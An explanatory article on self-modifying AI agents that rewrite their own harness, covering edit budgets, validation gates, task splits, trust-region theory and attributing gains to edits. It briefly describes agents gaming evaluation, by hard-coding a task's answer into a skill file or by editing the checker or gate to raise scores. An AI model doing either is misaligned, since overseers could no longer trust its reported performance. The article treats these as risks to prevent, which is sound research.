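# Bounded, validation-gated self-modification of AI systems: limiting the size of each edit, and what the results can prove

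## What a self-modifying agent changes, and how an edit is accepted

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It receives a task, calls a tool such as a command line or a file editor, reads the result, and continues until it stops and returns its work. The agent's behavior depends partly on the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and partly on the harness: the prompts, the tools and their descriptions, the memory, the control code that determines when the agent plans, acts or stops, and the checks that run before it finishes. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) writes the agent as a pair, A = (π, H), where π is the model and H is the harness. An agent modifies itself when software, rather than an engineer, rewrites some part of that pair based on evidence from the agent's past runs.

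An older, more ambitious name for this is recursive self-improvement. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity and so designs better machines. The term now covers a model that rewrites its own weights, as well as one that improves the pipeline that trains its successors or the software that deploys them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement.

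*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to the weights as slower, more expensive and more stable, and changes to the harness (which it calls the scaffold) as faster and easier to reverse. Research continues on both, and some groups now want to adjust the two together. But much of the current work, including the systems that cap the size of an edit and test it before keeping it, changes only the harness and leaves the model frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed. One reason is that the companies that own the strongest models rarely let outsiders alter the weights. Harness edits are also convenient, since anyone can read a change to a text file, compare it with the previous version and undo it.

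The harness also affects how an agent fails and how efficiently it works. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, cite comparisons in which the same model ran inside several commercial harnesses. The typical failures, such as quitting before testing the work or repeating a command that had already failed, depended on the harness's design rather than the model's family. The number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) used per solved task varied up to tenfold.

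### A spreadsheet agent and its skill file

A skill file is a part of the harness small enough to illustrate the whole problem. It is a text document of procedures that the harness places in the agent's context, the text the model reads, before work begins. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trains such a file much as others train weights. The finished files run from roughly 300 to 2,000 tokens, which a person can read in a few minutes.

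This section's example is an agent that edits spreadsheets. A user gives it a workbook and a request, such as "put each customer's total in column D", and the agent writes and runs Python code that changes the workbook. A checker program then opens the saved workbook and compares the cells with the right answer. The agent's skill file, like the starting file in *SkillGrad* (2026), has forty lines. It names a Python library for Excel files, shows how to load a workbook, set a cell and save, and lists a few pitfalls, such as row counts that may include empty rows with formatting. Every proposed change to the skill file is tested on 100 selection tasks before it is accepted. The agent and all its scores are illustrative, but Yang and colleagues observed its main failing in practice.

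The starting file shows the agent how to put a formula into a cell, but the Python library only stores the formula. Excel calculates it when somebody opens the workbook. The checker reads the cell's stored value without opening Excel, so it gets an empty result and marks the task as failed.

### One round of the loop

The incumbent is the version of the skill file now in use. A round begins with the agent working through a batch of tasks with the incumbent in its context. The harness records every message, tool call and output, along with the checker's verdict. Suppose the batch has 40 tasks and the agent fails 16 of them.

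A second role now comes in. The proposer is the model that reads these records and suggests edits. It can be the very model that runs the agent, or another one. Shah and Kathrotia note that a capable agent can do both jobs, which saves maintaining a second model, while a small or specialised agent needs outside help. (With an outside proposer the "self" in self-modification is a little generous: it describes the whole system, and not the model that does the tasks.)

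Reading one failure at a time works badly because a failed run mixes accidents, such as a mistyped search pattern or a tool that timed out once, with faults that will recur, and one run doesn't show which is which. The rules that the proposer writes against accidents stay in the file, which fills with clutter and contradictions over many rounds. Shah and Kathrotia therefore favour comparing many runs. They also want the loop to propose nothing when every tool call worked and every attempt still failed on the subject matter, because the model then lacks knowledge that a harness edit is unlikely to supply. In the spreadsheet case the comparison is easy, because in 7 of the 16 failures the agent wrote a formula and the checker found an empty cell.

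So the proposer drafts an edit, an instruction to compute the totals in Python and write the resulting values instead of formulas. The edited file is called the candidate. An edit budget limits the number of changes in each candidate, which prevents the proposer from also rewriting the other thirty-nine lines.

Next the agent runs the 100 selection tasks with the candidate in its context. The score is an average. If the agent attempts each of n tasks k times, and the checker gives each attempt a mark r between 0 and 1, then

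score = (sum of all the marks r) ÷ (k × n).

With one pass-or-fail attempt at each of 100 tasks, an incumbent that passes 60 scores 0.60 and a candidate that passes 64 scores 0.64. The four extra passes may not be due to the new rule. In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent combines ordinary code with a model whose output varies from run to run, so attributing a change in score to a change in the code requires allowing for that variation.

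The last step is the validation gate, the rule that uses the scores to decide whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. The simplest gate accepts the candidate only if its score is strictly higher. Here the candidate scored 0.64 and the incumbent 0.60, so the candidate replaces the incumbent and the next round starts from it. If the candidate had scored 0.60 or less, the loop would have discarded it, perhaps with a note to the proposer not to try the same edit again.

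### Why there are three kinds of task

Xia and colleagues describe a simpler loop, which they say most methods share. It uses the agent's runs on a single set of tasks to propose candidates, scores them on the same tasks, and keeps the version with the highest average, which may be the current one. A more careful design divides the tasks into a training set for proposing edits, a selection set for the gate, and a test set that is not used until the final report. Yang and colleagues split their tasks 2:1:7 by default. At that ratio, the spreadsheet agent would have 200 training tasks, 100 selection tasks and 700 test tasks.

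The first division, between training and selection tasks, guards against memorized answers. For example, a proposer that has read a failed training task might add the line "in the regional sales workbook, write 4,210 in cell D7", which fixes that task and helps with no other. A gate that scored training tasks would count the line as an improvement, even though it gains nothing on the selection tasks.

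The selection tasks cannot also supply the final result, even though the proposer never reads them, because the gate has used them to choose between candidates. After forty candidates, the survivor is the version that did best on those 100 tasks in those runs, partly through luck, which inflates its score. The rounds also build on one another, so a candidate in round ten starts from edits that survived because of the scores in rounds one to nine. Earlier results on the selection tasks have therefore already shaped it. This is adaptive reuse, and it continues for as long as the loop runs. An unbiased final score requires tasks that have not influenced any edit or selection.

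Using far fewer selection tasks than test tasks also makes practical sense. Every candidate has to run all the selection tasks, so twenty candidates require 2,000 runs at one attempt each. The test tasks run only at the end, and having many of them makes the final figure vary less by chance.

Published work does not always separate selection tasks from test tasks, and authors call both "held-out". *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the records of its held-out tasks from the proposer, but its gate scores those tasks in every round and rejects any candidate that passes fewer of them than the incumbent. The paper then reports results on the same tasks. A gain on them is therefore a selection score, and a loss would have been surprising. To interpret a held-out result, a reader needs to know whether scores on those tasks were ever used to make a decision.

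### From proof to benchmark

Programs that try out changes to themselves are much older than language models. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a system of the early 1980s that generated, modified and tested its own problem-solving rules, though it leaned heavily on its user to weed out the bad ones. Twenty years later came a proposal for a far stricter test. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite helps. The program starts with axioms about its hardware, its own code and its environment, and with a utility function, typically the reward it can expect over the rest of its life. One part of the code, the proof searcher, looks for a pair: a rewrite, and a proof that carrying it out now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When the searcher finds such a pair the program executes the rewrite,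 which may replace anything, the searcher included. Leaving the code as it is would also mean searching on for something better, so the proof shows that the machine has nothing to gain by waiting. The price is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. (Schmidhuber's own work of the 1990s, as Ren and colleagues recount, had used a looser rule that looks more like present practice: judge self-modifications by long-term reward, and undo the ones that fail.)

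An agent built on a language model cannot meet the strict test, because no usable axioms describe how the model will respond to a new sentence in its instructions or a new tool. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced proof with measurement. Their agent uses a frozen model and edits its own Python code, and they score each new version on a benchmark, a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic checks. The score guides the search but is not a strict gate. Every version that compiles and can still edit code enters an archive, and the system favours versions with high scores and few offspring when it chooses which to modify next. The bounded, gated systems of 2026 are more conservative. They carry one incumbent forward, restrict what a single edit may change, and admit a candidate only if its scores satisfy a fixed rule. Yang and colleagues do this for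 a skill file, while RRSI and Self-Harness do it for the wider harness. By giving up proof, all of these systems lose the breadth of Schmidhuber's theorem, which covers everything the axioms describe, including later rewrites. Their benchmark scores cover only a sample of tasks at the time of testing.

### What a reported gain leaves open

Suppose the spreadsheet agent passes 75% of its test tasks after twenty rounds, up from 60% for the original version. Anyone relying on that figure will want to know what caused the gain, whether it is real, and how far it generalizes.

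A rising score is weak evidence that an agent's edits fixed the failures that prompted them. An edit may have helped for some other reason, or the gate may have selected edits that scored well by chance. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) checked this in the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which usually draws the failure that prompts an edit at random. Across 145 modifications, the new version repaired that failure 12 times, compared with about 16 expected if the choice of failure had made no difference. He warns against reading too much into this, since the comparison would not detect an edit that removed a cause common to all of an agent's failures.

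An agent overfits when it improves on the tasks used for editing or selection but not on new ones. A loop that uses the same 100 tasks hundreds of times can easily overfit. Testing on untouched tasks can show whether the gain is real, if there are enough of them to distinguish a true 75% success rate from a 65% rate that scored higher by chance.

Even a perfect test set cannot show how far the gain transfers if its tasks come from the same source as those used to develop the agent. All 1,000 spreadsheet tasks come from one source, and one checker marks them. The rule about writing values instead of formulas suits that checker well, but it would be a problem for a bookkeeper who expects totals to update when a row changes, and it would not help an agent that repairs software. Tasks from a different source are out-of-distribution, and measuring performance on them takes a frozen transfer test,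 which runs the final version, unchanged, on tasks, models or domains that played no part in making it.

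## Setting the limit on one edit

The gate would probably reject a bad rewrite of the spreadsheet agent's skill file even without an edit budget. Yang and colleagues prefer to prevent bad rewrites before they reach the gate, because an unbounded rewrite can erase working rules, add instructions that contradict the rest, or fit the file to one local failure. They also limit edits because when consecutive versions differ too much, the record of which edits helped and which failed no longer applies to the file in use, and the proposer learns little from it.

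### Where the limit can go

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of changes. SkillOpt, Yang and colleagues' system, applies at most four edits to the skill file per step by default. RRSI allows three or four edits per candidate in the first round and only one at the end. This kind of cap doesn't restrict where the changes are made, so the proposer can still try a repair that nobody foresaw. Enforcing it also takes little compute, since a program can count the edits before the candidate is run.

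Systems differ in how they measure the size of an edit. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, counts the lines of code that a new version of the harness adds but not the lines it deletes, so the agent can always simplify the harness by removing code. *DUET* (2026), which alternates between improving a solver agent and a grader agent, counts each unbroken block of changed tokens in a prompt as one edit. If a candidate is more than 15% over budget, the model gets one attempt to trim it, and the system rejects it only if it still exceeds twice the budget. With a budget of four edits, a fifth triggers the retry, but a candidate that still has eight afterwards can be accepted.

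Other systems restrict where an edit may fall. *ModularRSI* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness for command-line work into five modules: the main agent loop, tool use, the handling of tool outputs, context management, and the check that the task is complete. It evolves each module separately from the same starting harness, and edits to one module do not reach the other four. Wu and colleagues separate the modules because it is hard to tell which mechanism improved the score if the whole harness changes at once. The system may make up to ten modifications per batch, provided that all of them stay inside the module. Modules that evolved apart may duplicate each other's work or conflict, so the agent adjusts how they interact in a final pass over the training tasks, during which edits are no longer confined to one module.

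Some systems narrow the declared list of editable places further for each type of edit. In *Sports Agent* (2026), a system for conversational data analytics, the diagnosis determines the type of edit. If the agent retrieved the right skill but the skill's rules were incomplete, the proposer edits that skill's content. If the agent never retrieved the skill, the proposer edits the descriptions and triggers that govern retrieval. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), each editing operator may write only to its assigned directories, so the operator that adds skills cannot alter the tools.

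Such a list needs enforcement. *SkillEvoReg* (2026) gives the editing model a wide view of the skill for context, but ordinary code sets which regions are writable and checks that the edit stayed inside them. If the limit were just an instruction in the prompt, it would hold only as long as the model followed it.

Xu objects that a list drawn up in advance leaves no room for mechanisms outside its categories. Xu's own agent began with a 49-line harness, could change any part of any file in it, and added truncation of long outputs, compaction of the history and an independent review of its work. But the first two would have fitted into Wu and colleagues' modules for tool output and context, and the review arguably belongs with the completion check. A list written by someone who knows how harnesses fail may therefore rule out few useful edits. If it does omit something, however, the loop can't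 reveal the omission, because the proposer can't submit edits outside the list.

Even Xu bars the agent from editing one component, the interface that calls the model, executes commands and records the runs. The checker, the gate and the selection tasks should also be off limits, because an agent that can edit how it is scored can raise its score more easily that way than by doing better work.

Another way to limit an edit is to protect a marked passage and let the proposer edit everything else, rather than list what it may edit. SkillOpt protects lessons that emerge only over a full pass through the training tasks.

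### SkillOpt's update, step by step

A step begins with 40 runs that use the current skill file. In the spreadsheet example, 16 of these failed and 24 succeeded. SkillOpt separates the failures from the successes and splits each set into groups of 8, which here makes two groups of failures and three of successes.

The proposer then reads each group and suggests edits. For a failure group, Yang and colleagues instruct it to find faults that several runs share, and forbid it to write task-specific values into the file. For a success group, they ask it to find habits that recur across runs but are not yet in the file. The proposer must return a structured list of edits, each of which appends text at the end, inserts text after a quoted passage, replaces a quoted passage, or deletes one. Because each edit gives its exact target, ordinary code can apply it and log whether it took effect. The current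 budget limits the number of edits from each group, so five groups and a budget of 4 can produce up to 20 proposals.

Next, the proposer merges the edits from the failure groups, then those from the success groups, and then combines the two sets, giving priority to corrections of failures. As it merges, it removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and estimates how many groups support each edit. It may drop an edit that came from only one group if the edit looks specific to a task. No two of the remaining edits may target the same passage.

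The proposer ranks the remaining edits, mainly by how widespread a failure each one addresses, then by whether it fills a gap in the file, how general it is and how concrete. In the example, the rule to write values instead of formulas would rank near the top because it addresses 7 of the 16 failures. SkillOpt keeps the top four edits and discards the rest, a step its documentation compares to gradient clipping in neural-network training. The limit falls from four to two over the run. The proposer estimates the ranking before any edit is tested, so the fifth edit may have been the most useful.

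The surviving edits go into the file together, and the gate compares the resulting candidate with the incumbent on the selection tasks. If the loop has already scored an identical version, SkillOpt reuses that score instead of running the tasks again. This saves money and prevents a rejected version from passing by luck on a second run.

When a candidate is rejected, a buffer records the failures that prompted the edits, the edits themselves and the drop in score. The proposer reads the buffer at later steps in the same epoch (one pass through the training tasks) so that it can avoid repeating a failed edit. The buffer empties when a new epoch starts, so the proposer can try a rejected edit again, which is reasonable if the file around it has changed. A separate set of notes, which only the proposer sees, keeps broader lessons about which kinds of edit tend to help from one epoch to the next.

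From the second epoch on, SkillOpt also makes a slower update. It runs 20 training tasks with both the file from the end of the previous epoch and the current file, then sorts the tasks into those that improved, got worse, failed both times or succeeded both times. The proposer uses this comparison to write a block of guidance between two markers in the skill file, replacing the previous epoch's block. The step-by-step edits, each prompted by 40 runs, cannot change anything between the markers, so they cannot erase guidance learned over two epochs.

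The edit budget does not apply to this block, which is free text. In the paper, the block had to pass the gate like any other change. According to Microsoft's *SkillOpt Documentation & Reproduction Guide*, the released code by default inserts the guidance into both the current file and the best file without testing it. Yang and colleagues introduced that default after submitting the paper, and they tell anyone who wants to match the paper's protocol to switch the test back on.

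### A budget that starts wide and narrows

Xia and colleagues calculate RRSI's budget for each round with the formula

b_t = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × (1 + cos(πt/T)) ÷ 2,

rounded to a whole number. Here t is the round, counted from 0, T is the number of rounds, b_max is the opening budget and b_min is the closing one. As t rises, the cosine falls from 1 towards −1, which takes the budget from b_max down towards b_min, slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. Xia and colleagues ran 20 or 40 rounds with b_max at 3 or 4 and b_min at 1.

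For example, in round 3 of a ten-round run with b_max = 4 and b_min = 1, cos(3π/10) is 0.588, so the budget before rounding is 1 + 3 × (1 + 0.588) ÷ 2 = 3.38.

| Round t | Before rounding | Rounded down | Rounded to nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.71 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.96 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2.04 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 1.62 | 1 | 2 |
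| 8 | 1.29 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.07 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 22 | 27 |

The direction of rounding matters more than one might expect with numbers this small. Rounding up would allow two edits in the last round, whereas Xia and colleagues want the closing rounds to carry a single edit. Rounding down meets that condition but grants the full budget only once. Rounding to the nearest whole number keeps it for three rounds. (Round 5 falls exactly on a half, which the table rounds up and Python's built-in function would round down to 2.)

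A wide limit at the start allows improvements that need several parts. Suppose the spreadsheet agent's harness would benefit from a tool that reopens the saved workbook and lists empty cells. The agent needs both the tool and an instruction to call it. With a budget of one edit and a gate that rejects ties, either part alone would probably score no better than the incumbent and be rejected. Xia and colleagues therefore let early rounds combine a few coordinated changes to discover new mechanisms.

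Later, the balance shifts toward smaller edits, because the common faults are gone and a bundle of edits has more ways to fit the quirks of the failures that remain. RRSI's proposer drafts from a pool of 80 edits, which allows 1,666,980 different bundles of one to four edits but only 80 candidates with a single edit. A single edit also makes it clear which change moved the score. By this stage the incumbent contains rules that have survived tests, so a large change puts more at risk.

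Xu added a budget after early exploratory runs without one, in which the harness accumulated patterns that held only for individual tasks and the agent was still making large edits in the last iterations. The budget fell along a similar cosine curve, from 500 added lines to 441, 300, 159 and finally 100. When the agent moved to a new kind of task, Xu raised the limit to 200 lines before lowering it again. This makes sense if a large budget is needed to add missing mechanisms, because a new domain is likely to reveal some.

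The cosine schedule comes from neural-network training, where it controls the size of each change to the weights. Its use there doesn't show that it suits text, and in Yang and colleagues' own comparison it did no better than a constant budget. A schedule can also respond to what happens during the run. *SkillAdam* (2026) sets the budget from a measure of volatility that it carries from one iteration to the next. SkillOpt has an optional mode in which the proposer picks its own budget, which makes the budget closer to advice than to a limit.

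### Why a few edits can be a large change

All of these budgets measure size by the number of changes, which is a poor measure even of length. Yang and colleagues report how much the skill file grew in six runs. On OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about documents, the file grew by 738 tokens (from 145 to 883) with one accepted update. On a mathematics benchmark, it grew by 225 tokens (from 154 to 379), also with one accepted update. Both runs used the default cap of four edits, though some of the added text may be end-of-epoch guidance, which the cap does not cover. The number of changes is an even worse measure in SkillOpt's optional rewrite mode, where the selected edits become suggestions for rewriting the entire file. The cap then limits the number of suggestions but not the number of lines that change.

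The choice of unit creates loopholes. *DUET*'s rule counts replacing every token in a paragraph as one edit, but correcting ten spellings in separate places as ten. Xu's rule counts only added lines, so removing the completion check from a harness does not count toward the limit.

The number of edits is an even worse guide to how the agent's behavior changes. Forty corrected spellings would probably leave the spreadsheet agent doing exactly what it did before. The rule about formulas is one line, and it could affect every task that asks for a calculation. Suppose that, when a user asks for totals, the agent writes a formula with probability 0.90 and a computed value with probability 0.10, and that the new rule changes these figures to 0.05 and 0.95. (The numbers are illustrative.) A standard measure of such a change is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences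 in probability:

(|0.90 − 0.05| + |0.10 − 0.95|) ÷ 2 = 0.85.

The scale runs from 0 (identical behavior) to 1 (no behavior in common). In this situation, editing one line out of forty changed the agent's behavior by 0.85. Deleting a single token, the "never" in "never overwrite the original file", could change it as much.

An edit can also have effects outside the part of the system it changes. In one run of *Harmony Harness*, a newly added skill fixed the task it was written for but broke two unrelated ones. Limiting where the proposer may write does not control when the agent will act on what was written.

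Edits also accumulate across steps. Twenty accepted steps of four edits each make 80 edits, enough to replace every line of the forty-line skill file twice without any step exceeding the budget. Shrinking the budget over time helps somewhat. Over 20 rounds, RRSI's formula with an opening budget of 4 permits 42 edits in total if the budget rounds down. But SkillOpt's run on a question-answering benchmark had 40 steps (400 training tasks in batches of 40, over four epochs), which makes 80 edits even at the minimum of two per step.

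The published runs used far less of this allowance because their gates rejected most proposals. SkillOpt accepted four updates in its question-answering run, which amounts to at most 16 of the budgeted edits, and Xia and colleagues accepted four edits over 20 rounds on office and legal work. A looser gate or a much longer run would allow many more edits. Even a few updates can leave little of the original, as in the question-answering run, where the file grew from 16 tokens to 857.

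Limiting the total requires a different kind of cap. *SkillSmith* (2026) keeps the material an agent reads from growing indefinitely by limiting the tokens of skill text and tool descriptions it may load for one task. The system's budget for the whole run counts the executions spent proposing and testing changes, including rejected ones, so it limits the search rather than the amount of change. To limit cumulative change, a builder could compare each candidate with the last version a person reviewed, as well as with the incumbent. This would matter most for behavior that the selection tasks do not score, where small shifts can accumulate unnoticed.

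### What a limit on behavior can prove

Reinforcement learning has a stricter version of the same idea. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. An algorithm collects experience with the current policy and uses it to choose a better one. But that experience shows how well actions turned out under the current policy, so it becomes less informative as the new policy leads the agent into different states. The algorithm therefore needs a way to determine how much it can change the policy before its estimate of the gain becomes unreliable.

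Conservative policy iteration, introduced by Kakade and Langford in 2002, limits each update by mixing the old policy with a new one. At each decision, the agent follows the new policy with a small probability α and the old one otherwise. In every state, the total variation distance between the mixture and the old policy is therefore at most α. In 2015, Schulman and colleagues extended the approach in Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which drops the mixture and directly limits how far the new policy's action probabilities can move from the old ones. The policies within this limit form the trust region.

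*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the problem in a general form. Let μ be the current policy and π the new one. The algorithm looks for the π that maximizes an estimated gain L(π), subject to

D_max(μ, π) ≤ δ,

where D_max is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. The estimate comes from experience with μ. It weights the advantage of each action, which is how much better the action turns out than the policy's average, by how much more or less often π would choose it. Where π equals μ, the estimate matches the true gain in both value and slope, and it may go wrong as π moves away.

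The theory also bounds the error. The true gain is at least

L(π) − C × δ²,

where C is a constant that depends on the size of the advantages and on how heavily future rewards count. For a change in a promising direction, the estimated gain grows roughly in proportion to the step, while the penalty grows with its square. Suppose, for illustration, that the estimated gain equals δ and that C is 5. A step of δ = 0.1 then guarantees an improvement of at least 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. At δ = 0.3 the lower bound is 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15, so the policy might still improve, but the theorem no longer promises it. A small enough step in the right direction provably helps.

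This result does not extend to a text budget, because a number of edits cannot be converted into a value of δ. In the spreadsheet example, one edit produced a distance of 0.85, and forty could produce a distance near zero. Without δ, the penalty term cannot be calculated, so there is no lower bound on the gain.

A builder could instead try to measure δ, for example by taking situations from past runs, presenting each one to the agent many times with the old file and with the new one, and comparing how often it chooses each action. A loop could use this estimate to reject candidates that change behavior too much. The estimate would still not support the proof, which requires the largest distance over all states the agent might encounter, because a sample can miss the worst state. There is also no simple way to shrink a step that turns out too large. An algorithm that adjusts weights can move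 a tenth as far in the same direction, but an added sentence can't be scaled down that way. Kakade and Langford's mixture would work in principle, with the agent consulting the new file for only a tenth of its decisions. After twenty accepted edits, however, the loop would be maintaining a blend of twenty-one skill files and would have lost its main attraction, a single document that a person can read.

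Trust-region methods for language models also combine proof with measurement. They usually limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The square of the total variation distance is at most half this divergence, so a divergence of 0.02 guarantees a distance of no more than 0.1. *TROLL* (2025) applies a limit of this kind to the probabilities of every token the model generates. *TeamTR* (2026) applies one to each update when training teams of language-model agents, and calculates a certified lower bound on the improvement. Updates inside its limit mainly adjusted a few tokens that were already likely, while those outside it changed the probabilities more widely. *TeamTR* also compares the certified improvement with the measured one and counts the stages at which the bound failed, which is a sensible check when the divergence itself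 is an estimate.

These methods do not cap the total change either. *TROLL* measures each change from the previous policy, so a long series of small updates can end far from where it started. Twenty steps of 0.1 add up to 2, but the distance between two policies can never exceed 1, so the limit on each step does not restrict the total. Where the theorem's conditions hold and the lower bound on each step's improvement is positive, however, every step raises the expected reward, so the final policy has a higher expected reward than the first, however different the two are. Twenty edits to a skill file have no such guarantee. Each edit needs its own evidence, which in these loops is a score on the selection tasks.

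## Why small edits make results easier to explain

A score on the selection tasks measures how well a whole version of the agent performs. To learn what one edit did, a builder has to compare two versions that differ only in that edit. If the model, tasks, scorer and computing budget stay the same, the difference between the two scores estimates the edit's effect, with some error from random variation between runs.

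When a capable agent makes the changes, keeping everything else fixed requires some enforcement. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AHE, a loop that improves a coding agent. The editing agent can write to the harness but can only read the verifier, the run records and the model's settings, so it cannot raise the score by switching models or giving itself more reasoning time. The loop also starts from a nearly bare harness with a single shell tool. If the starting harness had already suited the benchmark, Lin and colleagues could not have told whether a later gain came from the loop or from that harness.

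When a candidate bundles five edits, its score doesn't show how much each edit contributed. Including or omitting each edit gives 32 possible versions of the agent, but the gate scores only the incumbent, which has none of the edits, and the candidate, which has all five. The single difference between their scores combines 31 unknowns, made up of the five separate effects and 26 possible interactions among two or more edits. Scoring the other 30 versions on 100 selection tasks each would take 3,000 more runs.

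### What a bundle can hide

Suppose an incumbent scores 50 and the proposer has two edits to offer. The table shows two illustrative cases.

| Version | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 50 | 50 |
| First edit alone | 56 | 50 |
| Second edit alone | 47 | 49 |
| Both edits | 53 | 58 |

In case 1, the gate compares 53 with 50 and accepts the two edits, A and B, for an apparent gain of three points. But A alone would have gained six, and the harmful edit B is now part of the incumbent. The mistake can also affect later edits. RRSI logs the hypothesis, exact change and resulting score of every candidate, and Xia and colleagues have the proposer read that log in later rounds. In such a loop, B would be logged as part of a success, and the proposer might write more edits like it.

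Testing one edit at a time solves case 1 but fails in case 2, where the edits are the tool that lists empty cells and the instruction to call it, the same pair that needed a wide opening budget. The tool alone gains nothing, and the instruction alone lowers the score by a point because the agent wastes a few steps looking for a tool that doesn't exist. The loop therefore never reaches the version with both edits, which scores 58.

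The two cases differ in their interaction, which is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not explain:

interaction = both − first alone − second alone + incumbent.

In case 1 the interaction term is 53 − 56 − 47 + 50 = 0, so the effects add. In case 2 it is 58 − 50 − 49 + 50 = 9.

A builder who doesn't want to score every subset can start from the full bundle and remove one edit at a time, which takes only five extra versions for a bundle of five. This exposes B, since the score rises from 53 to 56 without it. In case 2 it shows that both parts matter, but it can't divide the credit: removing the tool costs nine points and removing the instruction costs eight, although the pair gained only eight in total. It makes more sense to count the tool and its instruction as one edit. A "small" edit, for the purpose of explanation, is one idea that can succeed or fail on its own,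 however many lines it takes. (The example treats the scores as exact. On 100 real tasks, three extra passes could easily be luck, and small effects need much larger samples.)

### Gains that do not add up

Lin and colleagues looked for interactions between the components of a finished harness. Ten rounds of AHE on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, raised the pass rate from 69.7% to 77.0%. They then added one evolved component at a time to the starting harness. The memory added 5.6 points, the tools 3.3, and the middleware (code that steps in between the agent's actions) 2.2. These gains sum to 11.1 points, more than the full harness's 7.3. The new system prompt lowered the pass rate by 2.3 points. On the 30 hardest tasks, the starting harness with only the memory added reached 63.3%, ten points more than the full harness. Lin and colleagues think the memory,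 the middleware and the prompt all push the agent to verify its work before it finishes, so together they use up steps on repeated checks. They tested the prompt's separate effect only in the starting harness, which lacked much of what the prompt relies on, so their experiment doesn't show that the prompt harms the finished harness.

ModularRSI, which evolves five modules of a harness separately, had a larger shortfall between the combined gain and the sum of the separate gains on the same benchmark. Wu and colleagues ran each of the 89 tasks three times, and their percentages correspond to 127 successes for the starting harness. Each module alone added between 5 and 8 successes, for a total of 31 (11.6 percentage points). The combined harness added 13 (4.9 points), even after an extra pass in which the agent resolved conflicts between modules. One module alone had also cut the average run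 from 34.7 steps to 22.5, but the combined harness took 35.6.

These shortfalls are weaker evidence of interaction than they look, because every gain in a set is measured from the same starting score. If Wu and colleagues' starting harness had scored four successes too low by chance, the true separate gains would total 11 and the true combined gain would be 9, a shortfall of only 2. A builder who wants to measure interactions should run the starting version more often than the others.

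Self-Harness nevertheless relies on the gains from separate edits adding up. In each round it tests several proposals separately against the same incumbent. It accepts each one that raises the pass count on one of its two task sets without lowering it on the other, then merges all the accepted edits into the next harness. In the algorithm Zhang and colleagues published, the merged version does not have to pass the gate. The loop scores it only at the start of the next round, as the new baseline, and has no step that restores the old harness if the new baseline is worse. Two edits that each gained four passes could together lose six, and the loop would continue from the worse harness. Testing the merged version against the old incumbent would prevent this, but it would require one more evaluation.

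Even when an edit passes validation on its own, its measured effect applies only to the version it was added to. Suppose the rule about writing values instead of formulas raised the spreadsheet agent's score by six points in round 3, and in round 12 the agent acquires a tool that recalculates the workbook before saving. The rule may now have no effect or even lower the score, but the log still shows a six-point gain. To find out what an old edit contributes now, a builder has to remove it and score the current version again.

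### A record for each edit

Scores show whether an edit helped, but explaining the result also requires knowing how it helped. In Self-Harness, the proposer submits an audit record with each edit before the edit is tested. The record lists the failure the edit targets, the place it changes, its expected effect on the agent's behavior, and the risk of regression, meaning that tasks that worked before might now fail. The table shows such a record for the formula rule and adds the results that would count against each entry.

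| Field | Entry for the formula rule | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure targeted | The agent writes a formula and the checker finds an empty cell | These failures continue at the same rate |
| Place changed | The skill file's instructions for writing results | A comparison of the two files shows changes elsewhere |
| Expected effect | The agent computes totals in Python and writes the values | The agent still writes formulas, or the newly passed tasks involve no calculation |
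| Regression risk | Requests for totals that update when the data change | Such tasks passed before and now fail |

The first entry needs more than a label such as "timeout", because an agent may run out of time by repeating a broken command or by exploring for too long, and those faults need different repairs. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe every failure by what the verifier rejected, how the agent's behavior contributed, and which general mechanism was involved. Self-Harness groups two failures only if all three match. After the test, it also records the places changed, the pass counts on both task sets, the number of repeated evaluations, and the decision.

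The expected effect is a claim about behavior, so it can be checked against the trace, the full log of a run. Zhang and colleagues compare traces from before and after the edits. In one pair, an agent built on the model Qwen3.5 had to produce a script. With the original harness, it wrote the script, failed several times to modify it, deleted it and stopped, so the verifier found no file. The revised harness included an instruction, triggered by tool errors, to create any missing file immediately. With this harness, the agent recreated the script, fixed it, tested the output and left the file in place. The trace fits the stated mechanism, but it is one selected example. The final Qwen3.5 harness also had four accepted edits, so the trace can't show which of them made the difference.

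A stronger check is to count the predicted behavior across all tasks. When the spreadsheet agent went from 60 passes to 64, the edit may have fixed nine tasks and broken five. If the formula rule worked as described, most of the nine should be tasks where the agent used to write a formula and now writes a value. If six of the nine involve no calculation, the rule's record does not explain the gain, even though the gate was right to accept the edit.

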